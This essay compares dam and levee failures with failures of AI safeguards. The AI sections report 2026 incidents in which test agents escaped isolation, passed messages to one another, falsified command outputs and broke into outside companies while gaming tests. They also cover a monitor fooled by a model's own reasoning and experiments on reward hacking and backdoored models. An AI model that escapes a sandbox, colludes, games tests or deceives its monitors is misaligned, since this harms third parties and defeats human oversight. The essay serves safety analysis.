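An independent forensic team reported in 2022 that the most plausible cause was static liquefaction, in which loose, wet sand suddenly loses its strength. The team judged the disaster foreseeable and preventable. The long dispute over the spillways had been about overtopping, but the dam failed in another way, in a flood far smaller than the probable maximum. Larger spillways would still have helped that day by keeping the lake lower and reducing the load on the sand. Engineers have since used the two failures to check a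 computer model of dam breaches, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Journal of Dam Safety* (2023).

The evacuation went well partly because the river was already in flood, officials had told people near the lakes the night before to leave, and the embankment gave way in daylight. If the same sand had failed at 3 a.m. in dry weather, the same plan would have been much harder to carry out.

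### Oroville, 2017

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States, at 235 m. It has a concrete main spillway and, beside it, an emergency spillway, which is a low concrete wall at the top of a bare hillside. If the lake rises above the wall, water pours over it and runs down the hillside to the river. The dam was completed in 1968, and this first happened in 2017.

On 7 February 2017, a hole opened in the main spillway. Operators cut the flow to limit the damage, but more storms arrived, and on 11 February the lake spilled over the wall. The flow was a small fraction of what the designers had planned for, but within about a day it had cut deep gullies into the hillside, and the erosion was moving back toward the base of the wall. If the wall had collapsed, the top layer of the lake would have flooded the towns below. On the afternoon of 12 February, officials ordered about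 188,000 people to leave. Operators then sent far more water down the broken main spillway, accepting further damage to it, and the lake dropped below the top of the wall that evening.

The dam itself was never in much danger, and the wall held. But engineers had calculated that Oroville could pass an enormous flood only by assuming that the hillside would survive the overflow. Environmental groups had asked federal regulators in 2005 to require a concrete lining there, without success. A second independent forensic team blamed the owner, its regulators and the wider industry for failing for years to recognise the poor rock and the weaknesses in the spillways. Paper reviews had repeatedly missed the problem.

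Oroville also showed that floods from spillway failures are worth mapping, as well as those from dam failures. California soon passed a law requiring the owners of all but low-hazard dams to map the floods that a failure of the dam or of its major spillway structures would cause.

### Where the planning breaks down

The hazard classification is probably the weakest part of this planning, because the spillway size and emergency plan both depend on it. If houses are built below a low-hazard dam, its failure could now kill people, but the dam still has a spillway sized for the 100-year flood and often only a minimal emergency plan. Dam engineers call this "hazard creep".

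The 1998 guidelines call for reviewing each dam's class at every inspection, or at least every five years. But reclassifying a dam can require its owner to build a much larger spillway, while the developer who built the houses downstream usually pays nothing. The owner generally has no say over that development and has good reason to hope for a lenient inspection. FEMA suggests that owners ask local planners what development to expect downstream before they settle on a design flood, and leave room to enlarge the dam cheaply later. This helps with new dams, but many old ones predate the current rules, and some states exempt them from newer standards because of their age. FEMA wants that blanket exemption to end.

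A dam's emergency plan goes out of date sooner than the dam does, because telephone numbers change and staff leave. The owner's plan also normally leaves out evacuation, which is the responsibility of local officials and is covered in a separate document. An exercise may be the only time anyone tries the two plans together before a real failure.

Many people don't know that they live or work near a dam, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (2017). This is partly deliberate. FEMA advises owners to number each copy of the emergency plan, ask holders not to duplicate it, and give the public only a version without technical details and contact information. The plan template in a FEMA training course is marked "not for public distribution". The worry is that an attacker could use the maps to pick a target.

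That worry is reasonable for drawings of a gate's controls, but much less so for a map of which streets would flood, because a competent engineer could work that out from public terrain data. People who have never seen the map have to judge the danger by the floods they remember, as those below Machhu II did. California now publishes its inundation maps, and the Corps has put maps for many of its own dams online.

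## Levees built to overflow without breaching

Unlike dams, levees often have no spillway, so in a large enough flood the river runs over them wherever the crest is lowest relative to the water. Raising the crest makes this rarer, but engineers can also design a levee so that overflow does less harm when it happens. They can armour the levee, choose where the water comes over, confine the water to a smaller area, or open part of the levee on purpose.

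These measures lower the loss given failure, if failure means floodwater getting past the levee. Suppose a river overtops a levee once in 200 years on average. The flood does $100 million of damage if the levee breaches, which happens in four overflows out of five, and $10 million if it survives. These numbers are invented and exclude the cost of the work.

| | Chance of overtopping each year | Chance of a breach if overtopped | Average loss per overtopping | Average loss per year |
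|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee as it stands | 1 in 200 | 80% | $82 million | $410,000 |
| Raised levee | 1 in 400 | 80% | $82 million | $205,000 |
| Armoured levee | 1 in 200 | 10% | $19 million | $95,000 |

Raising the levee halves the yearly loss, but each overflow is just as damaging, and probably more so, because the river is higher when the levee breaks. Armouring does better here only because the unarmoured levee usually breaches. If it breached in one overflow out of five, raising it would reduce the yearly loss to $70,000, compared with $95,000 for armouring.

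### How often overtopped levees break

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers knows of about 100 breaches among its 500 or so overtopped levee systems, or roughly one in five. Its risk assessments nevertheless assume that most levees will breach if water goes over them, because a significant flow will erode any landward slope that has no armour or other reinforcement.

The record and the assumption are compatible, because the 500 systems presumably include many where the river rose only a few centimetres above the levee for an hour or two. Azhar and colleagues applied their statistical model to 11 locally built levees near Wilton, California, which are mostly silty sand. They estimated a breach probability of 32% to 91%, depending on the location, for an overflow lasting less than a day, and 73% to 98% for a longer one. Their estimate for a levee there that breached in December 2022 was 91%. A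 planner who used the one-in-five average to prepare for a long, deep overflow would badly underestimate the risk.

The average is also rough because it counts levee systems instead of overflows, so a levee that survived two overflows and broke in the next appears only as a breach. But the Corps may not know of every breach. Assuming that an overflowing levee will breach is the safer error in an evacuation plan, but it's less clearly right for a budget. The Corps estimated in 2018 that armouring its levees against overtopping would cost about $8 billion, some of which might be spent on levees that would survive anyway. It estimated that better warning and evacuation would cost about $300 million.

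### Armour, low stretches and inner embankments

Armour is a hard or erosion-resistant surface, such as rock or concrete, on a levee's crest and landward slope. Builders can also lay an apron at the foot of the slope or wall, where falling water would otherwise dig a hole. Armouring a whole levee is expensive, so engineers often armour one stretch and build the rest higher. This extra height, called "superiority", makes the river overflow at the armoured stretch first.

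The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Managed Overtopping of Levee Systems* (2019), a design bulletin that has since expired, describes how to size the low stretch. The designer looks up the largest flow that each foot of the chosen armour can withstand, picks a length and depth for the stretch, and simulates the flood. If the flow exceeds that limit, the designer makes the stretch longer or shallower, or chooses tougher armour, and runs the simulation again.

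By the weir formula, a 500 m stretch set half a metre below the rest of the crest carries about 300 cubic metres a second when the river reaches the top everywhere else. A 2 km stretch carries the same flow with the water only 20 cm deep, and each metre has to withstand a quarter as much flow. The longer stretch can use lighter armour but needs it over four times the length.

The location of the overflow matters at least as much as the armour. The Corps suggests putting it at a golf course, an old river bend, a pond, the least developed land or the downstream end. *Overtopping of Flood Control Levees and Floodwalls* (Smith and Munsey, 1986) describes a Corps project where a flood 2 feet (0.6 m) above the design level at the downstream end would have stood 10 feet (3 m) above it at the upstream end. If the builders had added the same 3 feet of spare height everywhere, the river would have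 gone over the levee upstream, run fast through the town, filled the leveed land and spilled back out over the downstream levee. To prevent this, designers calculate the river's surface for a series of floods larger than the design event and shape the crest so that the river overflows first at the chosen place.

An early, controlled overflow gives people some warning before the river tops the rest of the levee. It also leaves water behind the levee, which weakens the inflow if another section breaches later.

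However, a low stretch, or notch, may let water in during a flood that the levee would otherwise have contained. Engineers give levees spare height because their flood estimates may be wrong, and a notch removes some of that height. Smith and Munsey call this a logical paradox, though they note that engineers use notches anyway. A notch also gives only limited protection, since a big enough flood will go over the whole levee.

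Inner embankments confine water from an overflow or breach to one part of the leveed land. But a small compartment fills faster than a large one, so inner embankments can make a flood more dangerous for people living in the part that floods. They work best when the part that floods first is nearly uninhabited.

A fuseplug is a section of levee that engineers build lower than the rest so that it overflows and washes out first, much as a fuse blows before the wiring burns. The levee still breaches, but where engineers have prepared for it. The best-known American example is on the Mississippi.

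### Birds Point-New Madrid, 2011

The Birds Point-New Madrid floodway is a strip of Missouri farmland of about 130,000 acres (530 square kilometres), just downstream of where the Ohio River joins the Mississippi. Congress authorised it in 1928, after the disastrous flood of 1927. One levee runs along the river, and a second runs 3 to 10 miles (5 to 16 km) farther back, so the strip can fill without flooding the land to the west. According to a Corps information paper, *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), opening the floodway in the largest flood the system is designed for would divert 550,000 cubic feet (15,600 cubic metres) of water a second and lower the river by about 7 feet (2.1 m) near Cairo, Illinois.

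The Corps used the floodway once in its first eight decades, in 1937. Workers tried to cut the levee with picks and shovels, then turned to dynamite. Under the plan in force since 1986, crews pump liquid explosive into pipes buried in the fuseplug. They start preparing when the river gauge at Cairo reads 59 feet and are supposed to finish by 60. If forecasters expect the river to keep rising, the president of the Mississippi River Commission, the federal body that runs flood control on the lower river, can then order the explosion before the gauge reaches 61.

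In 2011 that was Major General Michael Walsh. *Divine Providence* (Camillo 2012) describes the two days before the opening. Camillo is the commission's historian and was with Walsh for much of that time.

| Time | Cairo gauge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May, afternoon | About 60 feet | Walsh orders crews to load the explosives, but lightning stops them |
| 2 May, 8 a.m. | About 61 feet | Forecasters raise the expected peak from 61.5 to 63.5 feet |
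| 2 May, 10 p.m. | 61.7 feet | Crews blow up the upper fuseplug |
| 5 May, 7 a.m. | 59.6 feet | The day forecasters had expected the peak |

Missouri sued to stop the opening, but the Supreme Court refused to block it on the evening of 1 May. By the next morning, water was already running over the fuseplug. In Cairo, it was seeping under the levee and bringing up soil.

*Documenting the Stages and Streamflows Associated With the 2011 Activation* (Koenig and Holmes, 2013) reports that the river at Cairo fell more than 0.4 feet (12 cm) in the first hour after the explosion and nearly a foot (30 cm) in six hours. The river had been rising until then, so the drop is good evidence that the floodway worked. By 5 May the river was nearly 4 feet (1.2 m) below the forecast peak, but this is a weaker measure of the benefit because the forecast had changed by 2 feet in one morning and the heavy rain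 stopped soon after the floodway opened.

The flow into the floodway peaked at about 400,000 cubic feet a second, less than the plan allowed for. The flood was somewhat smaller than the design event, and crews running short of explosives had blown up 9,000 feet of levee instead of 11,000.

The water displaced 230 people and flooded their homes. It flowed in through the gaps until 8 June. Camillo cites an estimate of $85 million in lost crops and more than $156 million in wider economic losses, not counting damage to buildings and roads.

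The Corps has since maintained that the opening saved billions of dollars, according to the Southeast Missourian. KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013) gives a figure of $234 billion in damage prevented, but that covers the Corps's whole system of levees and floodwalls, so it is little help in judging what the floodway added.

Missouri had argued that the Corps should not open the floodway at all, but later critics said it had waited too long. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* argues that several days of delay needlessly endangered Cairo, a poor, majority-black city of 2,800 people, and caused millions of dollars in avoidable damage. Camillo's account partly supports this. The plan called for explosives to be in place by 60 feet, but Walsh ordered crews to load them only when the river had reached that height, and the Corps set them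 off when it was well above 61 feet.

The Corps had reason to wait before blowing up the levee. It had prepared or considered opening the floodway in 1950, 1983 and 1997, and each time the river stayed below the trigger. Opening it then would have flooded farms needlessly. But this doesn't explain the delay in loading the explosives, which crews could have safely removed if the river had fallen.

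### Choosing who gets flooded

Choosing where a levee overflows means choosing whose land floods. A Missouri congressman complained in the 1920s that the floodway would make his district a "dumping ground" to protect Cairo. After the floodway was opened in 1937, the Corps's chief, Edward Markham, told Congress that no plan was satisfactory if it depended on deliberately flooding people's homes, even if the government had paid for the right. Smith and Munsey describe flooding farmland before a city as a value judgement.

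Engineers who only minimise damage in dollars will tend to send the water toward cheap property, and often toward poorer people. The choice in 2011 was a partial exception, because the floodway protected a poor city.

It's easier to persuade people to raise a levee than to armour it, because raising it makes floods behind it less frequent, while armour helps only when a flood overtops the levee anyway. Accreditation for flood insurance adds to the problem. A low levee may need more height to qualify for the 1% flood, but armour against larger floods doesn't help it qualify. About 30% of the accredited levees in the Corps's portfolio are still at moderate to very high risk. The American Society of Civil Engineers (2024) noted that the country has no national standard for levee design and suggested that draft federal guidelines say more about the residual risk from overtopping.

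The floodway's history shows the pressure to raise levees. The 1928 design set the fuseplug to overflow at 55 feet on the Cairo gauge. Later plans raised it to 60.5 feet, which spared the farms from smaller floods but let the river climb higher against Cairo. In 1991 engineers studied raising the upper section to 64.5 feet and letting it overflow on its own. They found that this would require $140 million of work on levees, floodwalls and pumping stations elsewhere. The change would have shifted flood risk to other people, and Congress never authorised it.

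One reply to the charge of unfairness is that the government can pay landowners. By 1942 it had bought flowage easements, which are permanent rights to flood land, on 106,858 acres in the floodway at an average of $17 an acre. The total, about $1.8 million, was far less than the crop losses of 2011, though later buyers could know about the easement and pay less for the land. The government never bought easements on some low-lying land, because a court held that the river would already have covered it by the time the floodway opened.

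After 2011 the Corps looked at alternatives, according to the Southeast Missourian. Buying out the whole floodway would have cost $582 million, and replacing the explosives with gates $449 million.

Easements also help keep people out of the water's way if they restrict building as well as permit flooding. The 2019 bulletin suggests buying such restrictions wherever a levee is meant to overflow. About 3,000 people lived in the floodway in 1937, and the water displaced 230 in 2011. Much of that decline is probably due to farms needing fewer workers, but it made the choice to flood the land far less harmful.

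The stronger reply is that if nobody chooses where the water goes, it will go through the levee's weakest point. According to the Corps's paper, most of the floodway would have flooded in 1937 even without the dynamite, because the levee was already breaking on its own. In 2011 the weakest point might have been the ground under Cairo. Leaving it to chance would have spared officials the decision, but it wouldn't have given anybody an easement, a warning or time to move their belongings.

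## Which AI safeguards can make a failure worse, and the evidence

Levee breaches and dam failures are destructive largely for physical reasons, but people make them worse by building on the land below, letting other defences lapse or trusting a bank that looks sound. AI safeguards don't share the physical causes, so any resemblance lies mainly in how people behave.

Developers may release more capable models because a safeguard is in place, or rely on one safeguard and leave the others weak or switched off. A single cause may make several safeguards fail at once. Training may remove only the faults that testers can see.

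The evidence for these four mechanisms is uneven. Company reports on incidents in 2026 document reliance on a single safeguard fairly directly. Experiments have shown that training can leave hidden faults. The idea that safeguards share weaknesses rests mostly on theory. Developers do release stronger models because they rely on their safeguards, but nobody has measured whether this makes failures more harmful.

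### Stronger models behind a filter

The levee at Natomas drew new building onto the land behind it. Similarly, an AI developer can release a more capable model, or let a model act with less supervision, because a filter or an access rule is in place. Fewer people then get dangerous help from the model, but the help they get is more dangerous.

Developers' own documents show that releasing a model depends closely on its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a set of protections called the ASL-3 deployment standard for models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic says it meets the standard with filters that block dangerous uses in real time and stronger filters that look for jailbreaks afterwards. It also exempts some users from the blocking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for hacking. Models on general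 release have filters that block work such as writing malware, while selected partners can use one of the most capable models, Claude Mythos 5, without them.

Permissions work the same way. OpenAI's coding tool has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks the first model's requests for elevated permission and either blocks them or asks the user. This makes it easier to leave the first model working alone. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, its comparable filter would have stopped two of the company's three main incidents of unauthorised access. Three cases are too few to give a failure rate, but a user who stops watching because the filter is on is exposed to whatever it misses.

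The break-even rule for levees also applies to AI safeguards. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for dangerous help. Without a filter, the developer releases only a weak model, and each answer does 1 unit of harm.

| | Dangerous answers per year | Harm per answer | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no filter | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Strong model, filter stops 99% | 10 | 50 | 500 |
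| Strong model, filter stops 98% | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Strong model, filter stops 95% | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

With the 99% filter, total harm halves even though each failure is fifty times worse. If the filter stops only 95% of requests, total harm is two and a half times what it was with the weak model. The difference between 99% and 95% is hard to measure before release, because the people who will try hardest to get around the filter haven't tried yet.

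Sometimes a safety filter isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The outlet drew on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, and considered the lapse the most serious thing in it. The 133 million figure measures unfiltered use and is not evidence that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

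The comparison with levees is weakest on what would have happened without the protection. To say that a filter made a failure worse, we have to know what the developer would have released without it. Engineers can simulate the same flood without the levee, but nobody can rerun a company's release decision. A company worried about its competitors might have released the same model anyway, and then the filter only helped.

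A breach floods everyone behind the levee, while an ordinary jailbreak gets one user's request past an AI's filter. The closest thing to a breach is what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, which gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Once someone publishes one, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it.

### Leaning on isolation

The inner levee east of New Orleans was low because its builders had expected the outer levee to absorb the surge. In 2026 two AI companies found that they had relied on the isolation of their test computers in a similar way.

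OpenAI uses a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can break into computer systems. The models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. In July 2026, agents taking these tests escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass the tests by cheating.

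For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

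The numbers are approximate because the investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data.

Many of the agents had tasks that no one could complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The company also let some agents use far more computing effort than its customers can buy, and the agents that worked longest were the most likely to join in.

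OpenAI relied on isolation because much of what protects its products was off or missing:

- Filters that block high-risk hacking requests. OpenAI turned these off on purpose, since the tests were meant to show what the models could do.
- The standing instructions that tell its coding product to stay within bounds.
- The automatic reviewer that checks risky actions.
- Monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI had concentrated on its staff's own use of coding agents, not on research tests.

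Other monitoring did raise alarms, and the dates in OpenAI's report show how much time there was to act on them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | An alert points to agents probing the research network | On-call staff trace it to the tests and let them continue |
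| 5 July | A second alert; agents have taken control of a shared service | Staff shut the service down and rebuild it, and the tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
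| 19 July | An alert shows odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore detected nothing until eleven days after the agents got out for the second time, and it connected them with the break-in nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion and announced it. The alert on 19 July concerned other agents that were attacking OpenAI, not the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

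OpenAI argues that the missing safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company checked. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

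These are a company's own estimates, made when it already knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed them. The effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who saw the alert in June let the tests continue.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models hadn't needed to escape, because a setup mistake had left the tests, built by an outside partner, connected to the internet. The instructions told the models that they had no connection.

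Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. In August, Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR found a fourth incident, from January, which a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

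Anthropic's incidents were smaller than OpenAI's. There were seven runs in total, each with a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the company had no adequate process for checking that an environment was sealed before a test began. For most tests, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only afterwards. It had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy that spring, but it overlooked the tests in that security drive, especially those run by outside partners.

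This is the best evidence for any of the four mechanisms, but trust in the isolation doesn't explain every missing safeguard. Both companies had switched off the filters to get an accurate measurement, and would have had to do so however good the isolation was. Trust better explains the limited monitoring and the decisions to let a test continue after one alarm and restart it after another.

If the computers had not been isolated, no sensible developer would have run an unfiltered hacking test on them, so no agents could have escaped. That makes the comparison with no protection unusual, as if nobody would have lived on the floodplain before the levee. Isolation still allowed a great many tests to run without serious harm, and developers learn from those tests what their models can do.

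### When one cause defeats several layers

In New Orleans a single storm surge broke levees in several parts of the city on the same morning. Defences that look separate can fail together if the same load reaches all of them, or if their builders made the same mistake.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether methods for making AI systems behave safely have this problem. Developers often describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one layer can fail without causing disaster. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the layers failing independently. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions.

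Real cases lie in between, and a small overlap in the methods' failures is enough to make them far more likely to all fail together. Suppose that one situation in a hundred defeats all ten methods, and that their failures are otherwise independent. Each method can still fail one time in ten overall, but all ten now fail together about once in a hundred times, a hundred million times as often as independence implies. Adding an eleventh method that fails in the same situations would hardly change this rate.

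Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that could defeat a method:

- It costs too much for developers to use.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model begins early in training to pretend that it is well behaved.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads into general misbehaviour.
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
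- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

They judged seven methods against these conditions. Counting from their summary gives the following totals.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written rules | 6 |
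| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the internal signals linked to a trait such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system answers questions and explains, but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

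All five conditions that could defeat human feedback, the standard method today, could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. Combining these three methods, which are the easiest to add to current models, therefore gives much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer of these conditions, although nobody had yet built debate into a leading model. Of the conditions that Dung and Mai judged clearly, only the last could defeat both, and it could also defeat every other method except Scientist AI.

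The totals are rough. In the text of their paper, Dung and Mai suggest that deception and collusion could also defeat iterated amplification, which would raise its count to four. They also treat rising capability as a problem for Scientist AI, though their summary marks this as unclear. They call the analysis highly exploratory. More importantly, it identifies conditions that might defeat a method but doesn't estimate how often they would, and two methods with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. It also leaves out monitoring and other measures for catching a badly trained model, so it doesn't cover most of the layers that mattered in July 2026.

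The incidents include one direct case. Anthropic tested several monitors on its transcripts, including one that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. This monitor caught the other incidents but missed the worst one. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and the monitor accepted this. The same bad reasoning got past both the model's training and the monitor meant to back it up. Filters that checked the model's actions would have blocked them.

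OpenAI's agents came close to another shared failure. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined, contained command results that agents had falsified. All the falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. If the tampering had affected those logs, every safeguard that depends on them could have failed for the same reason.

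Weaknesses that safeguards share mostly make a complete failure more likely rather than worse, but they do affect how much harm follows when one layer fails. If a filter fails and monitoring is independent of it, someone will probably notice and step in, but if the same trick fools both, the harm can continue until an outsider complains.

### Faults that training leaves behind

Water can carry soil out from under a levee whose turf looks sound, and people trust the levee until it breaks.

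Safety training could have a similar effect on an AI model. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which they taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempting sabotage. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training, using chat-style conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a tester who only chatted with it would have thought the problem was solved.

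This experiment is the closest AI parallel to the levee with soil washing out beneath it. It shows that safety training can leave a fault in place, but not how often this happens, because the researchers planted the knowledge of cheating themselves. Dung and Mai cite an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) that had a similar result. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger, and three standard training methods applied together did not remove the behaviour.

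In August 2026 Anthropic described a larger test of how such faults arise. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. It then placed the model in simulated versions of that summer's incidents, with another AI system simulating the outside world. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own scoring, and it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

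That comparison is good evidence that cheating in training can cause serious misbehaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because Anthropic wasn't testing whether safety training would hide the problem.

In a smaller example from Anthropic's ordinary training, a model scored well on a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, without becoming more honest. The company noticed this in February 2026, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. During a month-long pause that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including chances to cheat and broken tasks. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated checks.

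Training a model against behavior that a monitor can see may also teach it to hide that behavior. Anthropic therefore tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

The incidents suggest that hidden faults also reach finished models. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. It was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world.

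The newer models' lower rate is also evidence that the levee comparison has limits. Anthropic found that adding more safety exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the kind of biased reasoning seen in the worst incident. Training that includes agent work can apparently reduce faults that training on conversation does not, whereas improving a levee's turf won't stop a leak beneath it.

Nobody has compared the harm from a model that has had safety training with the harm from the same model without it. Without that training, the model would probably behave worse in most situations, but its faults would be obvious, so a developer would be less likely to give it access to email, money or computer systems. One untested argument is that chat training could make a model look trustworthy enough for that access, which would make a hidden fault more dangerous, just as a hidden flaw in a levee is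 more dangerous when people have built a town behind it.

### Where the comparison with water breaks down

People who want to get past a filter search for its weak points, and so do some AI agents. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had abused and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by early the next day agents had found another way out. Repairing a levee in one place normally makes it safer, because a river doesn't search for another weak point.

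Hydrologists can estimate the 1% flood from decades of river records because a river behaves in roughly the same way whatever anyone builds beside it. Attackers, however, change their methods when a safeguard changes, and their tools improve, so a filter that worked well against past attackers may not work against future ones. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own biological-weapons filters and compared it with people competing for cash rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all eight questions against each of three generations of the filters. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months.

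The same difference sometimes helps the developer, who can find weak points by automated attack before anyone else does. Unlike water, an AI agent may also stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that the systems were real. Anthropic suspects this was luck, because in most reruns the model continued.

The hazard behind an AI safeguard is also different in kind. Unlike water behind a dam, which engineers can measure, refused requests don't accumulate behind a filter, so each refusal adds no pressure and a failure doesn't release the earlier ones. The hazard is what the model can do, which changes only when the developer trains, equips or replaces the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from two models of similar size, but Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, accounted for only about 5% of the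 activity. Most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The split depends partly on how many agents of each kind were running, but it suggests that the same isolation can hold back very different hazards while looking the same from outside.

Putting a more capable model behind an old safeguard is much like raising a dam, because a failure then does more damage. A broader version of this argument is that successful safety work lets AI grow more powerful before something goes wrong.

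AI safeguards also fail far more often than levees, usually with much less harm. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents with AI agents across the major companies. Most jailbreaks end with one person reading an answer they shouldn't have. A levee designed for the 1% flood may stand untested for a century and then fail catastrophically. AI developers can learn from many small failures, and they can switch a model off everywhere once they realise something is wrong, as OpenAI had done with its research model by 25 July.

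Frequent small failures can also mislead, because a run of harmless ones gives little information about the rare harmful one and may teach staff that an alarm usually means nothing. On 27 June the alarm was correct, and the staff correctly identified the cause but still saw no need to stop the test.

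## The argument that safety measures let AI grow more dangerous before it fails

In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) turned the idea that safety work lets AI grow more powerful before it fails into an argument against much of that work. They start from the premise that AI could destroy humanity and conclude that safety work may increase that danger. They present this as a puzzle because the premises look plausible but most people will reject the conclusion, so readers have to decide which premise to give up.

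### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is 4 feet (1.2 m) up when she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from much higher might kill her. They conclude that giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

An AI system may be in the same position. If it keeps growing more powerful and is certain to fail at some point, a safety measure that only postpones the failure makes the failure worse, because a more powerful system does more harm when it fails.

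This version requires certainty about everything, which Cappelen and colleagues think is more than they need. There may be spikes and pillows on the ground, so that a high fall sometimes does less harm than a low one. It is enough that higher falls are worse on average. The argument then has four premises:

- Certain failure. A safety failure will occur.
- Getting worse. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
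- Comparison. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- Common decency. If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

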